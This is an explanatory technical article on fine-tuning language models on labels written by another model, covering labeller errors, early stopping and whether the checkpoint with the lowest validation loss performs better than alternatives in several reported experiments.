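# Fine-tuning language models on labels written by a model: checkpoint selection by validation loss and the spread of labeller errors

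## What it means to train a model on labels written by a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on examples that pair an input with the output the model should give. People used to write most of those outputs, but in many current projects a language model writes them, sometimes an earlier version of the model being trained. The model that writes the outputs is the labeller (much of the literature calls it the teacher), its outputs are the labels, and the model that learns from them is the student.

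The arrangement is cheap and often works, but the labeller makes mistakes, and the student may learn them. The developer must also decide when in training the student was best, usually by checking how well saved copies of it predict examples set aside beforehand. Those examples generally carry labels from the same labeller, including its mistakes.

### One run from start to finish

The tutoring company Preply wanted to mark which points of grammar learners attempted in transcripts of their English lessons, and whether they got them right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this acceptably with long instructions, but it would have cost too much to run for every learner. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) describe how they trained a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on GPT-5.4's output to do the same job.

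The team first collected prompts, each containing a learner's sentence and a corrected version. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a label that named which of 34 grammar concepts were involved, quoted the exact words concerned, judged each use correct or incorrect, and explained the incorrect ones. To clean the labels, GPT-5.4 reviewed 100,000 of them using hints from a conventional grammar parser, and a program removed any that broke fixed rules, such as those quoting words absent from the sentence. GPT-5.4 also wrote 90,000 new examples to cover rare concepts and typical errors. After the team removed duplicates and all sentences that also appeared in the test sets, about 187,000 examples remained.

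The team used nine tenths of the labelled examples as the training set and one tenth as the validation set. After each small batch of training examples, an optimiser adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the labels more probable. A full pass through the training set is an epoch. Four times per epoch, the team measured the validation loss, which is roughly how little probability the student assigned to the validation labels. They ended the run after three measurements without improvement, a practice known as early stopping. They then applied the lowest-loss rule, which keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest validation loss. That checkpoint came midway through the eighth epoch.

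Humans provided judgements only for the final test, where two annotators worked independently and a third settled their disagreements. On 689 sentences typical of everyday lessons, the student correctly identified the concept, wording and verdict for 85.2% of the annotations, while GPT-5.4 with its production prompt did so for 62.9%. The student cost about a sixteenth as much to serve as GPT-5.4.

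The student probably beats its labeller by such a margin mostly because of how Celikik and colleagues prepared the data. It learned from better labels than GPT-5.4 gives in a single pass. When they trained the same small model on GPT-5.4's raw annotations, it found only 44.5%. They also warn that GPT-5.4's systematic biases may persist in ways that their benchmarks cannot fully reveal.

Other runs follow the same outline with fewer precautions. The guide to distilling a large model in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells developers to refine a prompt for the large model, capture its responses, keep those that meet their criteria, and train a smaller model on what is left. The service saves a checkpoint after each epoch, since a model may improve early and then start to memorise its examples. (OpenAI is winding this platform down, though nothing in the procedure depends on it.)

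### What the training minimises

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the label. The SFT loss on one example is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to each label token, summed over the label. The prompt contributes no terms of its own. The student reads it, but the training software masks it out of the sum, which is the default for prompt-and-answer data in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool. The loss that such software logs is usually an average per token, so that long and short labels are comparable.

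Suppose the label is "wrong verb tense" and each word is one token. The student assigns a probability of 0.5 to "wrong", 0.8 to "verb" after "wrong", and 0.9 to "tense" after "wrong verb". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which sum to a loss of 1.02, or an average of 0.34 per token. If a training step raises the first probability to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to 0.43 and the average to 0.14. Validation loss is the same per-token average, taken over examples the student does not train on.

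The loss measures how well the student predicts the label, whether or not the label is correct. If the learner's tense was fine and GPT-5.4 had erred, the loss would still fall from 1.02 to 0.43 as the student grew surer of the wrong verdict. During training, the student also predicts each token from the label's earlier tokens, whereas in use it has to continue from tokens it has written itself.

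### Kinds of label

The simplest label is a class chosen from a fixed list or a span, which is a stretch of the input marked as something such as a person's name. These labels are short, and a program can score them by comparing them with the correct answers. Free-text answers are harder to judge because many wordings may be acceptable and an answer may be partly right. Each Preply label combines both kinds, so a program can compare its concept, span and verdict, but not its explanation.

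The remaining kind of label is a reasoning trace, in which the labeller writes out intermediate steps before a final answer. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual scheme. The labeller produces several samples for each question, each with a rationale and an answer. A processing step then selects or rewrites some of them, and the student trains on the result with the loss given above. The loss has one term per token, so most of the terms come from the reasoning. In a trace with 1,990 tokens of reasoning and 10 of answer, the answer supplies 0.5% of the terms. A trace can also reach the right answer through faulty steps, so checking only the answer can miss errors in the reasoning.

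### Another model as labeller, or the student itself

The main reason to use another model is cost. People are slow and expensive annotators, and a large model that already performs the task is expensive to run at volume. Training can also replace instructions. GPT-5.4 needed a 3,810-token prompt to annotate grammar, whereas the Preply student uses a 375-token prompt. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) gives a technical reason as well: SFT requires only the labeller's text, while some rival methods require its token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models do not generally release.

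Self-labelling, where the labeller is the student or an earlier version of it, removes the need for a stronger model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) report large gains from it in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, even though the student already produces the outputs it learns from. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, discarded only empty responses and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without testing the code. The share of problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models in the study improved by between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

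The gain depends on how the team drew the samples. Training a model on samples from its own unaltered probabilities does not, on average, push its weights in any direction. Zhang and colleagues altered those probabilities by changing the temperature (how random the sampling is) and cutting off unlikely tokens, so the student learned the altered probabilities. According to them, this suppresses stray tokens where the code allows only one sensible continuation and keeps variety where several approaches are open. Adjusting the temperature of the original model without training brought it to 43.5% at best. Self-labelling can therefore help even when nobody has checked the labels, although the evidence here comes from one pass of labelling and mainly from one kind of task.

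### Where the practice comes from

Researchers were training models on labels written by a model before chatbots existed. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained an image classifier on a few labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's own most probable class as the true label for each unlabelled digit. With 100 labelled digits, this reduced test error from 21.9% to 16.2%. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. It trained small networks on the full set of class probabilities from a large one, a method it called distillation. Unlike a single written label, these "soft targets" show which wrong answers are nearly right. In 2022, researchers extended the approach to free text and reasoning with language models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write rationales for questions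 with known answers, kept the rationales that led to the right answer, and retrained the original model on them. It then repeated the cycle with the improved model as labeller. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 tasks written by people, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. An expert judged only 58% of a sample of the answers correct, yet the model became far better at following instructions. In the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), developed at Anthropic, a model answered 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, then criticised and revised its answer to each prompt four times using written principles. A pretrained model was then fine-tuned on the revisions.

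### Random and systematic errors

GPT-3 could learn from answers of which four in ten were faulty, which suggests that the number of errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. The harm depends largely on whether the errors form a pattern. Random errors can't be predicted from the input, but systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of input, so a student model can learn them as though they were part of the task.

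Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compare random and patterned label errors. They deliberately corrupted the training labels of a small model that sorts messages, such as customer questions by topic, and left the test labels unchanged. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, so that a mislabelled login question could end up under any other topic, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. It fell by 7.4 points when they changed the same share but gave each topic one fixed wrong label, so that all mislabelled login questions became password questions.

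Scattered errors tend to cancel out because no single wrong topic collects many login questions, but errors that favour the same wrong topic do not. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because each figure rests on one training run and Khan and Misri used the test items to help choose which wrong topic to pair with each correct one, which may exaggerate the difference. The experiment also tested a mild form of error, since chance still decided which login questions were mislabelled and about four in five kept the right label. A labeller that misfiled every login question of a certain type would leave the student no correct examples of that type to learn from.

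### Three things called "compounding error"

Writers use the phrase "compounding error" for three processes that have different causes and call for different remedies.

Inheritance happens within a single round of labelling and training, when the student repeats the labeller's mistake on the same or similar inputs. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess-playing model that follows instructions about style, includes an example. Its developers trained a one-billion-parameter labeller on descriptions of games written by a 31-billion-parameter model. The facts of the games contradicted 4.7% of the larger model's labels and 4.5% of the student's, but similar rates do not prove that the two models erred on the same games. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares where the errors occur, in a task where models mark names in text.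 The labeller had also gone wrong at 79% of the places where the student missed a name and 55% of those where it gave a name the wrong type. Some of that overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model, so these shares are better read as upper limits on the proportion of such errors that the student learned from the labels.

In the stricter sense, errors compound when they grow from one round to the next, as each student labels the data for its successor. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes two ways to run such rounds. Some methods, such as STaR, train the original model again each round on the newest labels, while others continue training the latest student. Old mistakes can survive through the labels in both cases, but through the weights only when training continues from the latest student.

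If every student copied its labeller's 5% error rate exactly, the rate would still be 5% after ten rounds, so inheritance alone does not make errors grow. Suppose, as a simple example, that each student keeps 80% of its labeller's error rate and adds two percentage points of its own. The rate then climbs from 5% to 6%, then to 6.8%, and levels off at 10%. If each student adds only half a point, the rate falls towards 2.5%. Whether errors compound therefore depends on the balance between what each round corrects and what it adds, which has to be measured.

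The phrase is also used for mistakes that build up within one long output, which can happen even when the labels are flawless. The student has trained only on the labeller's text, so once it makes a mistake, it must continue from a context that no demonstration contained. More demonstrations of the same kind never directly show it how to recover, as *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* observes of models that carry out tasks in many steps. People often argue that long outputs are therefore bound to fail. If each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an output of 600 tokens is free of error 55% of the time, and one of 3,600 tokens only 3% of the time.

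*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that models often correct themselves midway and that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a less rigid version, in which earlier mistakes stay in the context and raise the chance of failure at each later step, but it offers its formula as an intuition, without measured values for the parameters. Fine-tuning can cause the problem. In *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small models trained on long reasoning traces, a model with seven billion parameters lost 30% of its accuracy in arithmetic after training on 8,000 traces, while its average output grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy gradually recovered as the number of traces rose, so training on long outputs does not necessarily cause a loss this large.

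## Why the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is kept

A student's loss on its training labels can keep falling long after the student has stopped improving at the task, because it can memorise individual labels, which does not help with inputs it has not seen. Early stopping and the lowest-loss rule, which the Preply team combined, guard against this. Developers used both on neural networks long before they fine-tuned language models, and not all of their reasons apply to labels that a model wrote.

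### The algorithm

The developer sets aside a validation set and chooses the number of training steps between evaluations (k) and the number of evaluations without improvement to allow (the patience).

1. Train for k steps and compute the validation loss.
2. If the loss is lower than at every earlier evaluation, save the weights as the best checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
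3. If the counter has reached the patience, or the planned steps have run out, stop and restore the best checkpoint. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Together AI, which runs fine-tuning jobs for customers, gives an example in its *Early stopping* documentation. A 120-step job is evaluated every 12 steps, and the lowest loss, 0.4213, comes at step 48. The job has a patience of two, meaning it stops after two evaluations in a row without improvement. The evaluations at steps 60 and 72 don't improve on the loss at step 48, so the service stops the job at step 72, delivers the weights from step 48 and refunds the remaining 48 steps.

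Stopping a run early to save money is a separate decision from keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If the developer lets the same run continue to its planned end, the validation loss of the checkpoint kept under this rule may be lower than if the run had stopped early, but it can't be higher.

### Where the procedure comes from

Prechelt studied the procedure systematically in *Early Stopping*, a chapter first published in 1998, which cites a 1990 paper by Morgan and Bourlard for the technique. Introductory texts of the time recommended stopping as soon as the validation error was higher than at the previous check. Prechelt showed that this rule works badly on real curves. When he trained a small network to classify samples of glass, the validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones)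 began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping after the first deep minimum, and reduced the error by 1.1%.

He then compared 14 stopping criteria over 1,296 runs with small networks. Some stopped training when validation error had risen a set percentage above its lowest value so far. Others compared that rise with how quickly training error was still falling, or stopped after several rises in a row. All returned the weights with the lowest validation error seen. Test error was about 4% lower with the slowest criteria than with the quickest, but training took about four times as long. No family of criteria had a large advantage over the others.

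"Patience" now has two meanings. JuliaHub, in its documentation for a Julia programming language package, defines it as a number of consecutive increases in the loss, which is Prechelt's criterion. Together AI counts evaluations that fail to beat the best loss so far. If the losses are 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.52 and patience is two, training stops at the third evaluation under Together AI's definition but continues under Prechelt's, because the loss never rises twice in a row.

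### What the tools do by default

In most of these tools, the developer has to turn on the lowest-loss rule. By default, Hugging Face's general training tool neither runs evaluations during training nor reloads the best checkpoint. The version for SFT keeps those defaults and trains for three epochs, so a developer who changes nothing gets the weights from the last step. If the developer turns on reloading, the tool compares checkpoints by validation loss unless the developer chooses another measure, such as accuracy. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* describes early stopping, an optional addition that checks after each evaluation whether the chosen measure has improved by more than a threshold. To save disk space, a developer can also have the tool write a checkpoint only when the measure improves. The example in Hugging Face's *Trainer features* tracks perplexity, the exponential of the average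 loss, which ranks checkpoints in the same order as the loss.

Together AI also leaves early stopping off by default. When a customer enables it, any decrease in loss counts as an improvement, the patience is two, and the first evaluation does not count against it. The service returns the best checkpoint only if it stopped the job early. If the job runs to its planned end, the customer gets the checkpoint from the last step. So if the loss was lowest at the second-to-last evaluation and rose at the last, the customer would seem to get the worse of those two checkpoints.

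By default, *EarlyStopping* in Keras, a neural network library, stops training the first time validation loss fails to improve and does not restore the best weights. Ludwig, another open-source toolkit, allows five rounds of evaluation without improvement. If a research paper reports only "we used early stopping", readers can't tell how long the run continued after its best point or whether the final model came from that point.

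### One curve

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, recorded what happens when training goes on too long. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write worked solutions to problems from a university's mathematics competition. A second DeepSeek-R1 agent compared each solution with the official answer, and the team kept only those it judged correct. The student model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.15% of the total. They used problems from 2011 to 2021 for training and those from 2022 and 2023 for validation.

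| Iteration | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

At iteration 200, the validation loss of 0.374 corresponded to a typical probability of 69% for each token of the validation solutions (the exponential of −0.374). By iteration 1,000, this probability had fallen to 44% on the validation solutions and risen from 81% to 99.6% on the training solutions. The student had by then processed 4,000 examples drawn from at most 594 solutions, so it had trained on each one more than six times on average and could predict it almost word for word.

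Baral and colleagues then limited five new runs to 200 iterations. These students solved an average of 69.4% of the competition problems, compared with 67.6% for the student trained for 1,000 iterations. The problems include some from the training years, which probably raises the score of the longer-trained student because it had memorised them.

Prechelt attributes the turn in such curves to two sources of error, one that shrinks during training and one that grows. Early on, most of the network's error comes from having learned so little. As its weights grow larger and more varied, the network becomes more sensitive to the particular examples it was trained on, which adds error. The best checkpoint lies in the stretch of training where neither source dominates.

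The second source of error matters less when data are abundant. Prechelt cites theoretical work by Amari and colleagues in which early stopping brings no benefit when there are very many examples. A student trained for a single pass over a large set of labels has little opportunity to memorize them, and its validation loss may still be falling when the data run out. The rule then keeps the last checkpoint, as the default settings would.

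### Why loss, and not the number of right answers

The developer could instead have every checkpoint answer the validation questions and keep the one that gets the most right, but this takes more work. To compute the loss, the student calculates the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished label in one pass, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. Someone then has to grade the answers. Baral and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge because equivalent mathematical answers can look different. Of 197 answers marked wrong that they examined, 63 contained the right result in a form that the grading failed to recognize, such as an unreduced fraction.

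Loss also detects smaller changes than a graded score does. Suppose a developer grades 100 answers from a student that is right 70% of the time. Because the questions are a sample, the score has a standard error of 4.6 points, more than twice the 1.8-point gap between Baral and colleagues' two kinds of student. If the student's probability for an answer it already prefers rises from 55% to 90%, the score stays the same, but the loss on that answer falls from 0.60 to 0.11. If each label has 300 tokens, the same 100 examples contribute 30,000 terms to the loss, although neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

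The validation loss is still an estimate from a limited sample, and its curve can be jagged, as with Prechelt's 16 local minima. Picking the lowest of many such estimates also favours those that are low partly by chance, so the chosen loss tends to slightly overstate how good the student is. Developers need a separate test set to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is.

### Wrong labels and the order of learning

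Early stopping may also help when some of the labels are wrong. Image classifiers tend to learn the regular patterns in a dataset before they fit individual mislabelled examples, so a run that ends at the right moment may learn the task and leave many of the mistakes unlearned.

The usual explanation is that correct examples reinforce one another. Thousands of handwritten sevens labelled "seven" push the weights in similar directions. To fit a seven accidentally labelled "two", the network has to memorise features peculiar to that image, which generally takes longer.

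*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) traces this sequence on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with half of the training labels corrupted. The loss first fell quickly, then levelled off with a clear gap between a low loss on the correct labels and a high loss on the corrupted ones. In the last stage the network memorised the corrupted labels as well. In a harsher test with 80% of labels corrupted, an ordinary network trained to the end fitted every training label but recognised only 19% of the test digits. A network trained with a different loss function, which let it abstain on examples that looked random, recognised 76%. The correct labels evidently held enough information to learn the digits fairly well, but the ordinary network lost that ability as it memorised the corrupted ones.

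Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) found in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* that the test error of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fell to a minimum and then rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels. Fitting them also disturbed what the network had learned from the right ones. After the minimum, it misclassified more than half of the correctly labelled training examples at least once in any eight epochs. A checkpoint from just before that point has therefore fitted fewer of the wrong labels and kept more of what the network learned from the right ones.

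Direct measurements of this order in fine-tuned language models are hard to find, and there are reasons to expect differences. A pretrained model can often do much of the task before fine-tuning, so it may be late to fit an accidental wrong label that contradicts its own prediction. But it may also memorise quickly. Baral and colleagues' student was reproducing its training solutions within a few hundred iterations, and if a model memorises wrong labels equally fast, the useful interval before it does so could be short. Their run cannot test this, because they had removed the solutions with wrong answers before training.

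The argument applies only to random errors. A student should learn a systematic error about as early as a correct rule of similar simplicity, so no checkpoint would have learned the rule without the error. The validation loss would not reveal the error either if the validation labels also contained it.

### What the loss measures when a model wrote the validation labels

Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the labeller's label for it is y, and p(y) the probability that the student gives to y. Averaged over the labels that the labeller might write, the student's loss is −Σ q(y) log p(y). Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) log q(y) splits this into two parts:

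expected loss = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first part, H(q), is the labeller's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its labels are and does not depend on the student. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the labeller's. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The student therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the labeller's probabilities exactly, whatever the correct answer is. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* includes the two-class case, where the best prediction equals the probability of the label and the remaining loss is the entropy.

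The result also holds for the per-token average loss that training software reports. The number of tokens in a fixed validation set is the same for every checkpoint, so dividing the total loss by that number doesn't change how the checkpoints rank.

In practice, q describes the labels that reach the validation set after any filtering or correction. Baral and colleagues kept only solutions that agreed with the official answers, so a student that matched their q would nearly always reach the right answer too. With labels that accurate, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss is much like choosing by a test of correctness, but with less accurate labels the rule still favours the checkpoint that most resembles the labeller.

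Even a perfect labeller would leave a difference between predicting labels and answering questions. Consider a question with two possible answers, where the labeller says A 80% of the time and B 20%. A student that gives the same probabilities has an expected loss of

−0.8 ln 0.80 − 0.2 ln 0.20 = 0.50 nats

(the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), all of it entropy. A student at 0.99 and 0.01 has an expected loss of

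−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 = 0.93 nats,

because every B adds 4.6 nats to its total before averaging. Yet both students answer A if the developer takes the more probable answer. The table adds a third student, which leans towards B, and a second labeller, which always writes A.

| Student's probabilities for A and B | Its answer | Loss if the labeller writes A 80% of the time | Loss if the labeller always writes A |
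|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | A | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | A | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | B | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With the first labeller, the student that answers B has a lower loss than the one that is nearly certain of A. If A is correct and these are the only two checkpoints, selecting the lowest loss keeps the one that gets the question wrong. With the second labeller, the nearly certain student goes from the highest loss to the lowest, although no student has changed. A developer can cause that reversal by lowering the labeller's sampling temperature, since at temperature zero a model always gives its most probable continuation.

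Because of this split, a single loss also doesn't show how closely the student matches its labeller. Baral and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 through an interface that did not supply its full token probabilities, so they could not calculate its entropy. Their lowest loss of 0.374 might be mostly entropy, which no student could remove, or mostly the student's failure to match DeepSeek-R1. The later rise of 0.452 is easier to interpret because the validation solutions stayed the same. Apart from sampling error in a small validation set, the whole rise reflects the student moving away from its labeller.

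If the starting model writes the validation labels using its unaltered probabilities, p equals q before training begins. The expected loss is then already at its minimum, so the lowest-loss rule should keep the untrained checkpoint, apart from chance variation. If the developer alters the sampling, as Zhang and colleagues did, the rule favours the checkpoint that best matches the altered labels, whether or not the alteration made them more accurate.

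## How the lowest-loss rule performs in experiments

Developers of instruction-following models have found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often does not write the best answers. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) chose among their checkpoints with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) saw perplexity on held-out examples rise during fine-tuning while the answers kept improving, so they chose checkpoints by testing them on a small development set. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations written by people, so the mismatch is not limited to labels written by a model.

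In one run from *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a student model, Mistral-7B, for 15 epochs on about 4,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the instructions and the answers, building each example around a random pair of skills. For every epoch, the paper reports the student's loss on 100 held-out examples and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4-Turbo judge compares each of the student's answers with one that GPT-4-Turbo wrote, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the student wins, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

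| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate on 100 held-out instructions | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8% | 28.1% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The lowest-loss rule would have kept epoch 2, with a win rate of 16.5%. Kaur and colleagues instead used the win rate on the held-out instructions and chose epoch 11, with 29.77%. Between epoch 2 and epoch 15, the student's typical probability for each token of the held-out answers fell from 31% to 11%, yet its win rate nearly doubled. The win rate is also biased, because the judge was a version of the labeller. It measures how often that judge prefers the student's answers, not how often they are correct.

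The last epoch did slightly better than the one the team chose. From epoch 7 onwards, every checkpoint scored between 28.1% and 30.8% on the benchmark, while the win rate on the held-out instructions rose from 39.5% to 52.8% and then fell to 42.8% over three consecutive epochs. With only 100 instructions, chance could explain much of that swing. The held-out test was good enough to rule out epoch 2 but not to rank the later epochs.

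### Lowest loss against the last checkpoint

A selection rule can beat another and still be no better than keeping the last checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) separate three claims that writers often treat as one: that a rule selects better checkpoints with more validation data, that it works better than selecting by validation loss, and that the checkpoint it selects is better than the last one.

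The experiments covered 75 completed runs in 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training settings), most of them repeated with three random seeds. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Most runs trained on about 2,700 examples from MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions written by a language model, and the rest trained on commonsense questions. A typical run made about three passes through the data and saved 10 or 11 checkpoints, while a few longer runs made about nine passes and saved 31. Roughly 300 held-out examples were available for choosing a checkpoint, and each choice was scored on separate test questions.

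They compared three signals:

- Validation loss, as in the lowest-loss rule.
- Generated accuracy. Each checkpoint answers the held-out questions, always taking the most probable next token, and the rule keeps the one with the most answers that match the reference answers.
- Checkpoint agreement, which needs no reference answers. All the checkpoints in a run answer each question, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one. The rule keeps the checkpoint that gives the most common answer most often.

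Written out, the agreement score of a checkpoint c over n questions is

agreement(c) = (1/n) Σₓ 1[a_c(x) = a*(x)],

where a_c(x) is the checkpoint's answer to question x, a*(x) is the most common answer among all checkpoints, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten checkpoints answer 42 and three answer 40, the seven each gain a point, even if 40 is correct.

In the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss scored 0.76 percentage points lower on the test questions than the last checkpoint of the same run, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 1.32 points. The main comparison ignored tokens beyond the first 512, but in all 60 runs where Chang and colleagues recomputed the loss over complete answers, the same checkpoint had the lowest loss. When they kept only about five saved checkpoints per run, the lowest-loss checkpoint still scored 0.57 points lower than the last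 one.

### More validation data

For 60 of the mathematics runs, the team could also vary how many held-out examples each rule used. The table gives the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint minus that of the last one, in percentage points.

| Held-out examples | Lowest loss | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.75 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
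| 128 | −0.72 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 256 | −0.69 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| All (305 to 313) | −0.70 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

More data clearly helped the two rules that use generated answers, by 0.32 and 0.29 points. With all the data, generated accuracy beat the lowest-loss rule by 0.71 points and agreement beat it by 0.85, and both intervals lie above zero. Compared with the last checkpoint, either rule could be slightly better or slightly worse, with intervals of −0.33 to +0.35 for generated accuracy and −0.08 to +0.37 for agreement. Reporting only the 0.71-point gain would make choosing by generated answers look like an improvement, but the gain arises because the lowest-loss rule scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint.

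Using ten times as many examples hardly changes the results in the lowest-loss column, which suggests that the rule did not go wrong because 32 examples gave too rough an estimate. In these runs, loss ranked the checkpoints precisely but in a different order from accuracy. Generated accuracy is a coarse measure on a small set. With 32 questions, a single answer changes the score by 3.1 points, while the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differ by only 3.5.

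Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using a procedure fixed entirely in advance. With 1,024 validation questions, the lowest-loss checkpoint scored 0.96 points below the last one. The checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy and by agreement scored 0.09 and 0.12 points above the last one, differences again too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing by generated accuracy gave a result 0.87 points better with 1,024 questions than with 32, which implies that choosing with 32 questions was about 0.8 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. The lowest-loss rule also improved with more questions, by 0.42 points, though the interval was wide. On these tasks, a rough estimate of the loss may therefore account for part of the rule's deficit.

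The deficit does not appear everywhere. When the team drew 1,024 fresh validation questions for 12 of the existing runs on grade-school mathematics, the lowest-loss checkpoint was only 0.10 points below the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.97 to +1.36. All the runs used small training sets, and the configurations do not form a balanced design, so a developer can't use the averages to predict how the rule will do with a particular model and task.

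### How much a better choice could gain

Across the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy was on average 0.97 points more accurate than the last. Chang and colleagues tested how much of that advantage was real by splitting the test questions in half, choosing the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scoring it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. Nearly all the apparent advantage came from checkpoints that happened to do well on the questions used to choose them.

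The result makes any estimate of how far a selection rule falls short less reliable if the shortfall is measured from the best score on some set of questions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* measures it this way. The study compared loss with task success for agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and could search up to four times before answering. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote between one and four demonstrations for each of 1,000 training questions, which gave four training sets. The team trained the student on each set for three, five and seven epochs, for a total of 12 runs. They measured validation loss on Qwen3-235B's demonstrations for 818 other questions, and tested the student on a further 3,000 questions after every epoch.

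In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the first epoch had the lowest loss. The most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. By the paper's calculation, the lowest-loss rule would have given accuracy 2.1 to 6.7 points below that of the best checkpoint (median 3.9). The same 3,000 questions were used both to identify the best checkpoint and to score it, so these gaps are probably somewhat too large.

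*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* lists scores for every epoch, so the first and last checkpoints can be compared without choosing either by its score. The last checkpoint was more accurate than the first in all 12 runs, by 1.6 to 6.6 points and by 3.9 on average. The best checkpoint beat the last by at most 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty of a single score. On this task, stopping after the first epoch therefore lowered accuracy, while choosing among the later epochs gained little or nothing.

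The lowest-loss checkpoint's shortfall is several times larger than in the mathematics runs but smaller than in the run on GPT-4-Turbo's answers, where that checkpoint trailed the last by 14.3 points. Training length may be one reason. Most of Chang and colleagues' runs lasted about three epochs, so the lowest-loss checkpoint could not be far from the end, whereas Kaur and colleagues trained for 13 epochs beyond the minimum. But the tasks, models and measurement scales also differ, and nobody has varied training length alone across all three settings.

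### When the student memorises its training set

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained students far past the point at which validation loss starts to rise. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They made up to 51,200 weight updates per run, each on one trace, and varied the number of distinct traces from 51,200, each used once, to 200, each used 256 times. They tested the students on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

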